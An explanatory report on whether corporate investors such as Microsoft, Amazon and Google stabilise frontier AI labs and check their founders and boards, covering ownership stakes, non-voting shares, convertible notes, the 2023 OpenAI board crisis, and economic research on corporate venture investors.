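# Do corporate partners stabilize frontier AI labs and check the power of their founders?

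## Who funds the frontier labs, and what can the funders do?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit sit inside large technology companies, and Elon Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have no parent company of that kind. They get much of their money, computing power and sales from established firms, especially Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A corporate partner is a firm that invests in a lab and also trades with it, usually as a cloud supplier, chip supplier or reseller.

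People disagree about how these partners affect the way a lab is run. Some think they steady its finances, bring legal discipline and restrain people who otherwise answer to nobody: founders with a majority of the votes, or a small board that can dismiss the chief executive on its own. A partner can restrain them only if it is a check, meaning it has the power to stop a decision, a reason to stop a bad one, and a record of having done so. That power depends on what the partner owns and what its contracts allow.

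### Why a lab needs a backer

Training and running frontier models takes data centres full of specialised chips, and a lab has to commit to them years before the revenue arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. That is about twelve years of sales at the rate of its third-quarter revenue, which was $16.8 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its investors' backing probably does more to make such large commitments believable to the companies that build the data centres than to cover past losses.

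The partners have a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder lacks, because the lab spends heavily on their services. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including revenue-sharing payments (Microsoft's annual report, cited in Prior, 2026, *Microsoft Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). This is revenue, not profit, but it exceeds the total Microsoft had put into OpenAI by autumn 2025.

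### What an investor can hold

A share gives its owner part of the company's value and, usually, a vote on shareholder matters such as a merger or the election of directors. Companies can separate the two. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, the Class A shares offered to the public carry one vote each. Class N shares carry the same claim on value but no vote, except where the law requires one, and their holders are mainly strategic business partners.

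The board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. An investor with a board seat appoints a director, who has one vote among several and owes a legal duty to the company, not to the investor. A board observer attends the meetings and reads the board's papers but cannot vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI from late 2023 until July 2024.

A consent right is a contractual right to block a specified action, regardless of the size of the holder's stake. For example, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement in 2025 before it could turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

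A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares on agreed terms. Infobae reported that Amazon and Google bought such notes from Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, with conversion prices of about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. In November 2026 Anthropic marketed its shares at $70 to $78. A $1,000 note with the higher conversion price would convert into 198 shares, worth nearly $13,900 at $70 each. Until the holder converts the note, it is a creditor, so it ranks ahead of shareholders if the company fails but has no vote.

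### Who holds what

For Amazon and Google, the sums invested and the purchase commitments come from Bloomberg's reading of the October filing, which the Hindustan Times published as *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The stakes come from an amended November filing, which Asianet Newsable covered. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, gives the commitments that Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia made to Anthropic in late 2025. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* gives the figures for Microsoft's position in OpenAI.

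| Partner and lab | Money invested | Stake | Votes | Board seat or observer | Main commercial tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | About $13.8bn (2019 to October 2025) | About 27% (October 2025) | No power to appoint directors (October 2026) | Neither, since July 2024 | $250bn of purchases from Azure, Microsoft's cloud (agreed October 2025) |
| Amazon in Anthropic | About $18bn, with up to $15bn more to come on conditions (October 2026) | 14.7% after the listing (November 2026) | None | Neither (October 2026) | At least $110bn of cloud purchases through 2036 (October 2026); resale of Claude |
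| Google in Anthropic | About $23bn (October 2026), and $10bn more alongside the listing (November 2026) | 13.7% after the listing (November 2026) | None | Neither (March 2025) | At least $114.5bn of cloud purchases through 2033 (October 2026); resale of Claude |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Part of a round of up to $110bn (February 2026) | No reliable figure | No power to appoint directors (October 2026) | None reported | $38bn agreement for computing power (as of mid-2026) |
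| Microsoft in Anthropic | $5bn committed (late 2025), and a smaller sum alongside the listing (November 2026) | Under 5% (November 2026) | None on the shares sold alongside the listing | None reported | $44.9bn of cloud purchases (October 2026); resale of Claude |
| Nvidia in Anthropic | $10bn committed (late 2025), and $10bn alongside the listing (November 2026) | Under 5% (November 2026) | None on the shares sold alongside the listing | None reported | Supply of chips |

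Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic are inferred. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* noted that the prospectus names only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, as significant holders and omits companies that own less than 5% and are not selling. Microsoft and Nvidia both took part in the $26 billion private placement, in which seven technology companies bought non-voting shares at the public offering price. The other five were Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

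The reports that give Amazon the 14.7% of Anthropic shown in the table also mention a 12% limit on its ownership. The two percentages almost certainly have different denominators. Amazon's 1.92 billion Class N shares are 14.7% of Anthropic's total capital stock after the listing and the private placement, which works out at about 13.1 billion shares. The 12% limit governs how many of its notes Amazon may convert, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be within a 12% limit only if the total were at least 16 billion.

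A fully diluted count is about that large. It adds the shares that would be issued if employees exercised their options and lenders converted their notes. Bloomberg estimated in October that Amazon's outstanding notes could become 1.84 billion shares, or 11% of Anthropic, which implies a fully diluted total of about 16.7 billion. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 11.5% of that total. So the cap most likely applies to the fully diluted count, although neither Clubic nor the Hindustan Times says which share count it uses.

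Other reported percentages for Amazon's stake measure different things. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would hold 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the enlarged total. The 33.9% figure is its share of the Class N stock alone. The figure of nearly 20% that INDmoney discusses is based on dollar values rather than share counts. It is the $190.4 billion at which Amazon valued its holdings in June 2026, divided by Anthropic's latest private valuation of $965 billion.

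Google's 13.7% stake is below its 14.99% cap on either count. Google and Amazon can both waive their caps, though Amazon "has elected not to waive" its own, according to the filing. A cap that the investor can waive does little to protect the lab from that investor. It may be more useful to the investor, which can keep its ownership low during antitrust scrutiny while still holding the notes.

OpenAI's current ownership is less certain. Microsoft's 27% dates from the October 2025 restructuring, and *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) still gave that figure a year later, along with 26% for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. But OpenAI raised up to $110 billion in February 2026 from Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, at a valuation of $730 billion, and Microsoft did not invest, as Windows Central's *Microsoft watched OpenAI collect 110 billion dollars* reported.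 If OpenAI issued new shares for all of that money, Microsoft's stake would have fallen to about 23%. The difference hardly affects control, since the Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the board.

### What a partner can do with its position

A shareholder with enough votes can stop a single decision if it comes to a vote, but the partners mostly lack votes. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Class N stock generally becomes voting stock when a partner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon can pass votes to a buyer by selling its shares but gains none by keeping them.

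A board seat gives a funder less power than it may seem to, because one director can argue, delay and vote but can block a decision only if enough other directors agree. A board observer only gets information early, though the funder can use it elsewhere, such as in the next price negotiation. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

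Consent rights are the most precise instrument on the list because the holder can block a specified act without disturbing the rest of the relationship. The right doesn't extend to anything the contract leaves out, so a partner that can veto a restructuring may have no veto over the release of a model or the dismissal of a chief executive. The lab may also offer better commercial terms in return for consent, which gives the partner a reason to agree that has little to do with whether the act is wise.

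Paying in stages gives a partner some leverage over the lab between payments. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion contingent on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing allow Google to tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. Amazon's next $15 billion comes in $5 billion portions, each dependent on how much computing capacity Anthropic has reached. A partner can withhold a portion if the lab misses its milestone, but it cannot use the milestones to stop decisions they do not cover. The milestones also reward growth, so a lab that hit its revenue target by releasing a model too early would still have met the condition.

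Partners can use the same bargaining position to get a good price. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic in April at a $350 billion valuation. Other investors had bought in at $380 billion in February, and some had since offered to invest at more than $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).

Computing power is the partners' strongest source of leverage, but it is hard to use against a single decision. A lab that lost a main supplier overnight could not serve its customers or finish its training runs, and Anthropic concedes in its filing that moving its work to another provider would be "costly, time-consuming". Yet cutting off the lab would damage everything it does, including what it buys and sells through that supplier. It could also free the lab from its contract. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic cannot cancel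 its $110 billion commitment to Amazon unless Amazon commits a material breach, and Amazon would risk committing one if it withheld capacity in a dispute over governance. Labs have also reduced their dependence on any one supplier. OpenAI now buys from Amazon, Oracle, Google and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, so a threat from one of them is less serious than it was when Microsoft was the only supplier. A supplier could more mildly provide new capacity slowly or charge more for it, which could delay a particular project.

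Control of sales channels gives cloud companies a somewhat more targeted form of influence. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts; the cloud company bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In 2023 such sales made up only 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but by the first half of 2026 their share had reached 48%. In principle, a cloud company could decline to list a particular model, or ask for changes before listing it, and leave the rest of the business alone. The lab could still release the model and sell it directly or through another cloud. Outsiders also could not infer much about the model's faults from a refusal, because the cloud companies sell models of their own. Microsoft presented seven in 2026, and Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own products over Claude.

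A corporate partner can threaten a lab's existence by hiring away its staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders and most of the employees of Inflection, a smaller AI company, which then gave up building frontier models. To do this, a partner needs computing power, money for salaries and preferably a right to use what the staff have already built, but it doesn't need votes or board seats. Microsoft has such a right under its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs through 2032. Losing the staff would harm the whole lab, as a cut in computing power would, but a partner can threaten to hire them over a single decision and withdraw the threat once the directors reverse it. The threat works only if the staff want to leave, so much of the partner's power depends on them.

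## What is the argument that corporate partners are good for governance?

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that corporate partners improve the governance of frontier labs. Parts of the argument appear in interviews, news commentary and law articles. Many date from November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke about governance several times that week. His remarks are good evidence of what Microsoft wanted, but Microsoft was not a neutral observer because it had about $13 billion at stake.

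The strongest argument for corporate partners is that they keep a lab solvent, make it more careful about the law, and restrain founders and small boards. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a partner might pay a lab's bills for ten years and never object to anything its founder did.

### Financial stability

A lab's commitments for computing power run for years, so it needs a backer that will stay through bad times. Venture capital funds are not ideal. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, points out that they have a reason to encourage risky strategies, because they spread their money over many start-ups in the hope that one or two will make a fortune. A corporate partner can't write off a lab so easily. Microsoft had built products on OpenAI's models by 2023, and its share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal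 broke. A company in that position will probably supply money or computing power when other investors hesitate.

The lab's customers also care whether it will survive. TIME reported in May 2024 that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of the OpenAI crisis answering investors and clients who asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Microsoft's customers had similar worries. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) reassured them by pointing to a long-term agreement with OpenAI with "full access to everything we need". In *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's response to the OpenAI board debacle*, MacLellan (2023) called Nadella's handling of the crisis a masterclass.

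How strongly a partner prefers stability depends on what it holds. *Amoral Drift* observes that a supplier waiting for payment wants a stable customer, because it may not be paid if a risky strategy fails. A supplier that owns shares also gains when a risky strategy succeeds, so it minds the risk less. Amazon's cloud sales to Anthropic give it a good reason to keep the lab alive. But Amazon also holds Anthropic notes, which are legally loans but convert into shares at such a low price that nearly all their value depends on the share price. This makes Amazon's interest in the notes much closer to a shareholder's than a lender's.

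"Stability" can also mean keeping the same people in charge. When OpenAI changed its board and brought Altman back, Nadella welcomed a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Nearly everyone who deals with a lab benefits from its solvency, but keeping its management in place is good only if the management is good. A partner's success in funding a lab is therefore little evidence that it protects the right people.

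### Legal and compliance discipline

A young lab with large losses has few assets to lose in a lawsuit. Its corporate partner may have hundreds of billions of dollars in assets, a brand that customers trust, and regulators in many countries already watching it. The partner's managers therefore have more to lose from a lawsuit or scandal, and they employ lawyers and auditors to avoid both. They could pass some of this caution on to the lab by writing conditions into contracts or reviewing a model before selling it to their own customers.

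Unilever's ownership of Ben & Jerry's is a good example of a listed company losing value because of the conduct of a business it owned. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, other customers started counter-boycotts, and an activist investor intervened. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee what he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes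 in the paper.

Unilever clearly had a reason to intervene. But it was responding to people who could cost it money, and whether they were right depends on one's view of the boycott. Unilever also owned all of Ben & Jerry's. A partner that owns 14% of a lab normally can't lose more than its investment when someone sues the lab, so its legal exposure comes mainly from what it sells or does itself.

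A partner's own compliance procedures also don't necessarily change how the lab behaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage saying that Microsoft's safety framework for frontier AI is subject to the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". But it gives the framework only 10% for involving external auditors and 10% for having a board committee oversee risk decisions. These are ratings of a document, so Microsoft's actual practice may be better. Even so, good internal procedures at Microsoft would help OpenAI's governance only if Microsoft could extend them to a company it does not control.

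### A counterweight to founders and small boards

The argument against founder control is that one person can be wrong and nobody can overrule them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this point at a conference in Paris on 10 November 2023, when he asked whether people would have more confidence in technology from a non-profit or from a for-profit company "entirely controlled by one human being". In *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, The Economist took this as praise for OpenAI and a dig at Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls. But the solution Smith favored was a non-profit, not a corporate partner. Ten days later, Microsoft's chief executive was asking for changes to the governance of OpenAI's non-profit.

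Critics of small boards complain that a few directors can make an enormous decision and lose nothing if they are wrong. OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023, and four of them removed Altman. The Economist called the dismissal "amateurish" and noted that the board answered only to itself. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*, described the board as comparatively small and inexperienced, and reported that none of its members had a financial stake in the company. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, concluded that a board without a broad range of relevant experience can materially affect a company's finances and its relations with staff and investors. The board had once been more mixed, but by the time of the dismissal it had arguably moved away from corporate interests, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which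 mentions that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March 2023.

Not everyone blamed OpenAI's non-profit structure. Jason Schloetzer, who teaches business administration at Georgetown University, told Fortune (2023) that it "was sensible" given OpenAI's strategy, though he wondered about the pressure to make money.

A partner looks like a plausible counterweight because it has money at risk, staff who understand the technology, and a relationship with the lab that continues after a dispute. It can ask for the reasons behind large decisions and for notice of them, which is a modest request that most large investors would make. Nadella said in an interview in Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI* (2023) that "surprises are bad" and that major changes made without Microsoft in the loop were "not good".

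But a partner that restrains a small board can make the founder stronger. Unless a founder controls the votes, the board can usually dismiss him, and it may be the only body that can. If a partner stops the board from doing so, supporters of corporate partners can count that as a check on the board, but not also as a check on the founder. T T Ram Mohan asked "So, who is accountable to whom?" in the Business Standard, after describing the OpenAI affair as one in which a board fires a chief executive, the main investor reinstates him, and he then fires the board.

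A partner that restrained both the directors and the founder would support whichever had the better case, so it would need to know what each side's case was. Nadella told Bloomberg that nobody had explained to him what Altman had done, beyond a breakdown in communications, yet he said in the same interview that he remained confident in Altman. His support may have been a sensible way to protect Microsoft's business, but it wasn't a judgment on the merits of the dismissal.

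### What counts as a check

Large investors influence almost any company they fund, so influence alone is too weak a test of whether a partner is a counterweight. To count as a check, a partner must pass the stricter test of power, reason and record. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a similar standard in *Who Can Say No?* for anyone who claims to control frontier AI. They ask for a person who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it, and who has something to lose by failing to act. They also want evidence that someone has used or tested this power to stop decisions. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have a stake in the subject, but the standard is reasonable.

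A partner can check a decision only if its power covers that decision. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* lists ways that different groups could improve AI companies' governance. Investors can voice concerns, vote on resolutions, replace directors, sell their shares or sue, while corporate partners can use their market power. A partner with non-voting stock can't vote on resolutions or directors, and those votes are the most useful tools for stopping a particular decision. Some partners seem content with that. At Davos after the crisis, Nadella said he wanted "good stability" and was "not interested in a board seat", Business Insider reported.

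A corporate partner can have a reason to object that is too weak to make it act. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had a reputation to protect but still signed off on the energy company Enron's accounts while earning millions from it. Andersen collapsed along with Enron. A cloud company that sells computing power to a lab and earns fees from reselling its models has a similar conflict of interest.

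Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of Credit Suisse shows most clearly why a record is needed. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank, used many of them and expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A partner's record is harder to assess than a regulator's because much of it is private. An executive might telephone the lab, object to a release and get it changed without anyone outside hearing about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem and give more weight to decisions that changed after a challenge than to the number of outright stops. A documented change should therefore count in the partner's favour, but not the partner's own assurance that it has influence or a decision the lab had already made for other reasons.

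### Which harms would a partner stop?

A partner with full power to stop a release might still let a harmful one go ahead, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the release would earn the partner $3 billion but is expected to do $20 billion of harm to society. That is more than its total benefit to everyone, so it should not go ahead. The partner would bear 5% of the harm, or $1 billion, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own products. It would still gain $2 billion overall, so it would approve the release.

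If the partner's share of the harm rises to 20%, its expected cost is $4 billion. It would lose $1 billion overall, so it refuses, even though the model is no more dangerous and the partner's managers are no more ethical. In general, a partner that earns *G* from a release with expected harm *H*, and bears a share *s* of that harm, refuses when *s* × *H* is greater than *G*. In this example, it refuses when its share is above 15% ($3 billion / $20 billion).

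A partner has less financial reason to refuse a risk of rare catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it has. The same expected harm of $20 billion could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 trillion disaster. A partner responsible for 20% of that would in theory owe $4 trillion, but if it is worth $2 trillion, that is the most it can lose. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 trillion is an expected cost of $2 billion. This is less than the $3 billion the partner would earn, so it would accept the risk of catastrophe even though it would have refused an ordinary harm of the same expected size.

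The example suggests that partners will restrain harms that would cost them money. They will probably be fairly good at preventing outages, leaks of their customers' data, and illegal content in products that carry their own name. They will probably do much less about harms to people who have no claim against them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told TIME that the market does not handle some costs well, such as those from models that act autonomously, threats to national security, and damage to the economy. Amazon and Google would pay few of these costs.

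This matters most for the speed of release. Israel told TIME that a company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, while its safety researchers can be more confident about a model if they have longer to test it. A partner with shares and resale fees gets part of the gain from an early release, and it has little financial reason to ask for a delay unless the law makes it pay for problems that extra testing would have caught. A legislature or court could change that by making partners liable for more of the harm, so some of the restraint that supporters credit to partners depends on the law.

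The same reasoning implies that a partner will sometimes block things it shouldn't. If a new model would take sales from the partner's own products, the partner has a reason to delay it, however much the public would gain. Fried and Reiter report that Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, warns that technology companies may use their leverage over labs to advance their own interests at the expense of safety.

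### Amoral drift

The main opposing view is that partners are among the pressures a lab's governance needs to withstand. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company because it plans to make the company "dirty" and more profitable. Small shareholders may dislike the plan, but they sell because each knows that a few shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who see this coming adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep control. Many directors also think the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen even without a bidder.

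*Amoral Drift* adapts this theory to private AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to protect their missions by limiting what ordinary shareholders could do, but both gave large financial interests to their staff and suppliers, whom the note calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit, as shareholders do, and can also withhold something the company can't do without. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Employees had comparable leverage and a lot of money at stake, since OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. On this account, the board could dismiss Altman but couldn't run the company against the wishes of both groups, so it gave way.

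Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to fire Altman, reached a similar conclusion. In an article that TIME quotes, they wrote that self-regulation would be unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and called for governments to play an active role.

The weak point in *Amoral Drift* is its account of motives, which it admits is speculative. OpenAI's staff had money at stake, but they may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly. The theory fits the outcome but doesn't rule out those explanations. It also predicts pressure from any source of profit-seeking capital, so it doesn't show that corporate partners are worse than the alternatives. A lab that replaced Amazon with venture funds would still have investors who wanted growth, though each might have less power over the lab because venture funds don't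 control its servers.

The note discusses a type of debt that would instead discourage a company from abandoning its social mission. The lender would accept a low interest rate, and the debt would turn into shares if the company abandoned the mission. Existing shareholders would then lose money because they would own a smaller part of the company. Amazon's and Google's convertible notes don't serve this purpose under their reported terms, and the holders profit from a higher share price whatever causes it. The obstacle, also discussed in the note, is that few lenders would accept a low return for the sake of the mission.

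### The reply: guardians can do too much

Fried and Reiter give the best answer to this thesis. They use "guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They accept that guardians may give in to commercial pressure and do too little. But guardians may also do too much, because nobody can dismiss them for a bad decision or design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity. In the worst case, they harm investors and set back their own mission.

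Fried and Reiter argue that this happened at both companies whose investors could not remove the guardians. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in Israel, but the licensee gained the right to continue them permanently. OpenAI's directors apparently fired Altman at least partly out of concern for safety, but he returned, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually quit to start potential competitors. An investor who could have stopped the directors early might have served their mission better than they did.

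This is a good argument against giving a board unlimited trust, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. It comes from only two cases, and in both the guardians failed because a powerful company opposed them. Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's board, and Microsoft pressed for Altman's return. The directors misjudged their strength, but that doesn't show their decisions would have harmed the mission if the companies had accepted them. Fried and Reiter themselves say they do not know whether fully protected guardians at OpenAI are good for society.

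They see some merit in a compromise at Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the guardians. That reduces the danger of a reckless board, but it also makes it easier for investors to override a cautious one. Amazon and Google probably have little say over removal, since they hold non-voting stock. The decision would then belong to the holders of voting stock, the largest of whom are the founders.

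## What does research on other industries say about corporate investors and founder control?

Economists have studied corporate investors and powerful founders for decades in industries such as biotechnology, electronics and software. They can compare hundreds or thousands of companies, while frontier AI has only a handful of labs and a few years of history. But the studies measure outcomes that matter to investors, such as patents, profits, share prices and the replacement of chief executives, rather than harm to the public. So they test claims about company performance and leadership much better than claims about public harm.

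### Patience with losses

Many large companies have a corporate venture capital fund, an in-house arm that invests in start-ups. An independent venture fund raises money from outsiders and normally has ten years to return it, but a corporate fund has no such deadline. Corporate fund managers usually earn a salary and a bonus tied to the parent company's results, while independent managers typically keep a fifth of the profits on their investments. These differences suggest that a corporate fund would be more patient with a company that is losing money.

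Corporate investors are slightly more patient than independent venture funds. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) measured how long investors kept funding start-ups that eventually failed. Corporate funds lasted 2.62 years on average and independent funds 2.46, a difference of about two months. With controls for the investors' experience, specialisation and reputation, the gap was about four months. A lab whose cloud commitments run into the 2030s needs a backer that will keep funding it for much longer than these funds did.

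The study's main subject was innovation. Of 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004, 462 had at least one corporate investor. These 462 produced 26.9% more patents than the others in the three years before listing and 44.9% more in the four years from the listing onwards, and later patents cited theirs more often. But they were much less profitable. Two years after listing, they were losing 38% of the value of their assets a year, compared with 15% for similar companies without a corporate investor. Corporate investors were evidently willing to fund companies that, roughly like frontier labs, spent heavily on research and earned little at first.

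The patent figures probably overstate the investors' contribution, because the investors may have picked inventive companies. Chemmanur and colleagues therefore also followed start-ups from their first funding round, including those that never went public, and compared each one with its own earlier record. The start-ups with corporate money were not significantly ahead after one year. After five years, they were ahead by about 8% on the authors' logarithmic measure of patents, or about 5% among those that eventually went public. Among start-ups that failed, corporate money made no significant difference. The authors think corporate investors help, but concede that selection may explain part of the result.

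A corporate backer's patience also depends on its own needs. Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that companies set up venture funds after their internal innovation deteriorates, and close them when it recovers. If AI partnerships follow this pattern, a technology company that learns to build good frontier models itself would lose much of its reason to fund another company's. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have long contracts and large shareholdings that would make leaving harder than closing a venture fund. These mostly protect the lab against a sudden exit, but don't oblige the partner to pay for the next generation of models.

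### Trading partners with large stakes

Allen and Phillips (2000), in *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships*, studied investments that are more like a cloud company's one-seventh stake in a lab that buys its computing power than a venture fund's small stakes in many start-ups. They collected 402 cases between 1980 and 1991 in which a non-financial company bought at least 5% of a listed US company and kept the stake for at least two years. The median stake was 14%, almost exactly what Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic. In 150 cases the two companies also had a business agreement, for example to develop a product together or to supply parts.

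In the 21 days around the announcement of a purchase, the target's shares rose by 9.1% more than market movements would predict if there was a business agreement, and 5.5% more if there wasn't. The two groups differed more in their later performance. The changes below are medians, measured from the year before the purchase to the third year after it and adjusted for changes at similar companies in the same industry.

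| Target companies | Change in operating cash flow | Change in investment |
|---|---|---|
| No business agreement | +2.1% | +13.3% |
| Business agreement | +21.7% | +58.4% |
| Business agreement, industry with low research and advertising spending | +3.0% | +42.7% |
| Business agreement, industry with high research and advertising spending | +36.4% | +68.0% |

A stake alone did little, but a stake combined with a trading relationship in a research-heavy industry was associated with large gains. AI labs fit the second case well. Studies of venture funds found a similar pattern. *Do Corporate Venture Capitalists Add Value to Start-Up Firms?* (Ivanov and Xie, 2010) found that corporate investors add value only when the start-up has a strategic fit with the parent company. Chemmanur and colleagues counted the most extra patents when the start-up and the parent company shared an industry.

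Allen and Phillips think shared ownership helps because contracts cannot cover everything. A supplier may hesitate to build equipment that only one customer can use, since the customer could later demand a lower price. If the supplier owns part of the customer, a lower price matters less to both. Data centres designed around one lab's models raise the same problem, so this explanation probably applies to AI.

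Allen and Phillips's findings on money probably don't apply to frontier AI labs. Companies that were short of cash before a corporate investor bought their shares did not gain more than companies that had plenty, so Allen and Phillips concluded that relief from financial constraints was not an important motive. But the typical company in their sample was already listed on a stock exchange and had assets of about $50 million, while frontier labs have promised to buy several times more computing power than they could pay for from cash on hand. In *Corporate equity ownership and the governance of product market relationships*, Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006) studied more than 10,000 customer-supplier pairs and found that difficulty raising money, along with incomplete contracts, helped explain why customers bought shares in suppliers.

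Allen and Phillips also couldn't test whether having a partner helped companies survive. To measure performance over several years, they needed accounts for each year, so a company that collapsed soon after the purchase dropped out of the comparison. Their finding that companies did well with a partner applies only to those that survived.

The findings about board seats are the most relevant to whether a partner restrains management. The purchasers obtained seats in 237 of the 402 companies. Allen and Phillips found no evidence that a seat improved the target's share price or operating performance, after separating its effect from that of doing business together. Investment grew less when the partner had a seat. Allen and Phillips suggest that too much monitoring may discourage managers from developing new projects.

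This finding suggests that a partner's director does not improve a company's finances, but it is less clear evidence about whether the director restrains management. A director who talked management out of a reckless expansion would also reduce investment, which would look like harm in this study. To tell the difference, one would need to know which projects the companies dropped and whether they were any good.

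### When the partner is also a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models that compete with those of the labs they fund. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) uses a mathematical model to study investors whose own businesses are affected by the start-ups they fund. Such an investor can help a start-up in ways that no contract can fully specify, such as lending good engineers or introducing customers. Its willingness to help depends on whether the start-up's success raises or lowers the profits of the investor's own business.

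Suppose a partner owns 14% of a lab, so each extra dollar of the lab's profit is worth 14 cents to it. If that dollar also brings the partner 30 cents of profit on cloud services, the partner gains 44 cents and has reason to help the lab grow. But if the lab earns the dollar by taking customers from the partner's own models, and the partner loses 30 cents of profit as a result, the partner is 16 cents worse off and would prefer the lab to grow more slowly. With a 14% stake, this happens whenever the partner's own products lose more than 14 cents for each dollar the lab earns.

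Hellmann concludes that a start-up should take a strategic investor's money if its product complements the investor's business, choose an independent venture fund if the product is a mild substitute, and bring in both together if it is a strong substitute. A frontier lab complements a partner's cloud business but competes with the partner's own models, so the partner's attitude could vary by product. The partner might provide computing power generously but be slow to promote the lab's coding assistant.

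Start-ups seem to understand this danger. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) followed 701 start-ups in five technology industries from 1979 to 2003. The "sharks" are investors who have unusually useful resources and are unusually able to take a start-up's technology. Corporations took part in about one in five funding rounds, and 55% of the start-ups accepted a corporate investor at some point.

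Start-ups were more likely to take corporate investment when they needed an unusually large sum. A one-standard-deviation increase in that need raised the probability of a corporate investment by 10%, compared with 4% for a similar increase in the need for manufacturing capacity. Start-ups also took precautions, accepting corporate investors more readily in industries where trade secrets protected technology well, and in later rounds, when they had already built much of their knowledge into products. The strength of patent protection made no detectable difference.

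Katila and colleagues' finding about money fits AI labs, although the average funding round in their sample was only about $4 million. AI labs protect themselves differently from the start-ups in that sample. OpenAI could hardly rely on secrecy, because it gave Microsoft a licence to its technology. Labs instead take money from several competing companies at once, whereas only a quarter of the sample's rounds with a corporate investor had more than one. Having several competing partners helps protect a lab from exploitation, but it also weakens each partner's check on the founders.

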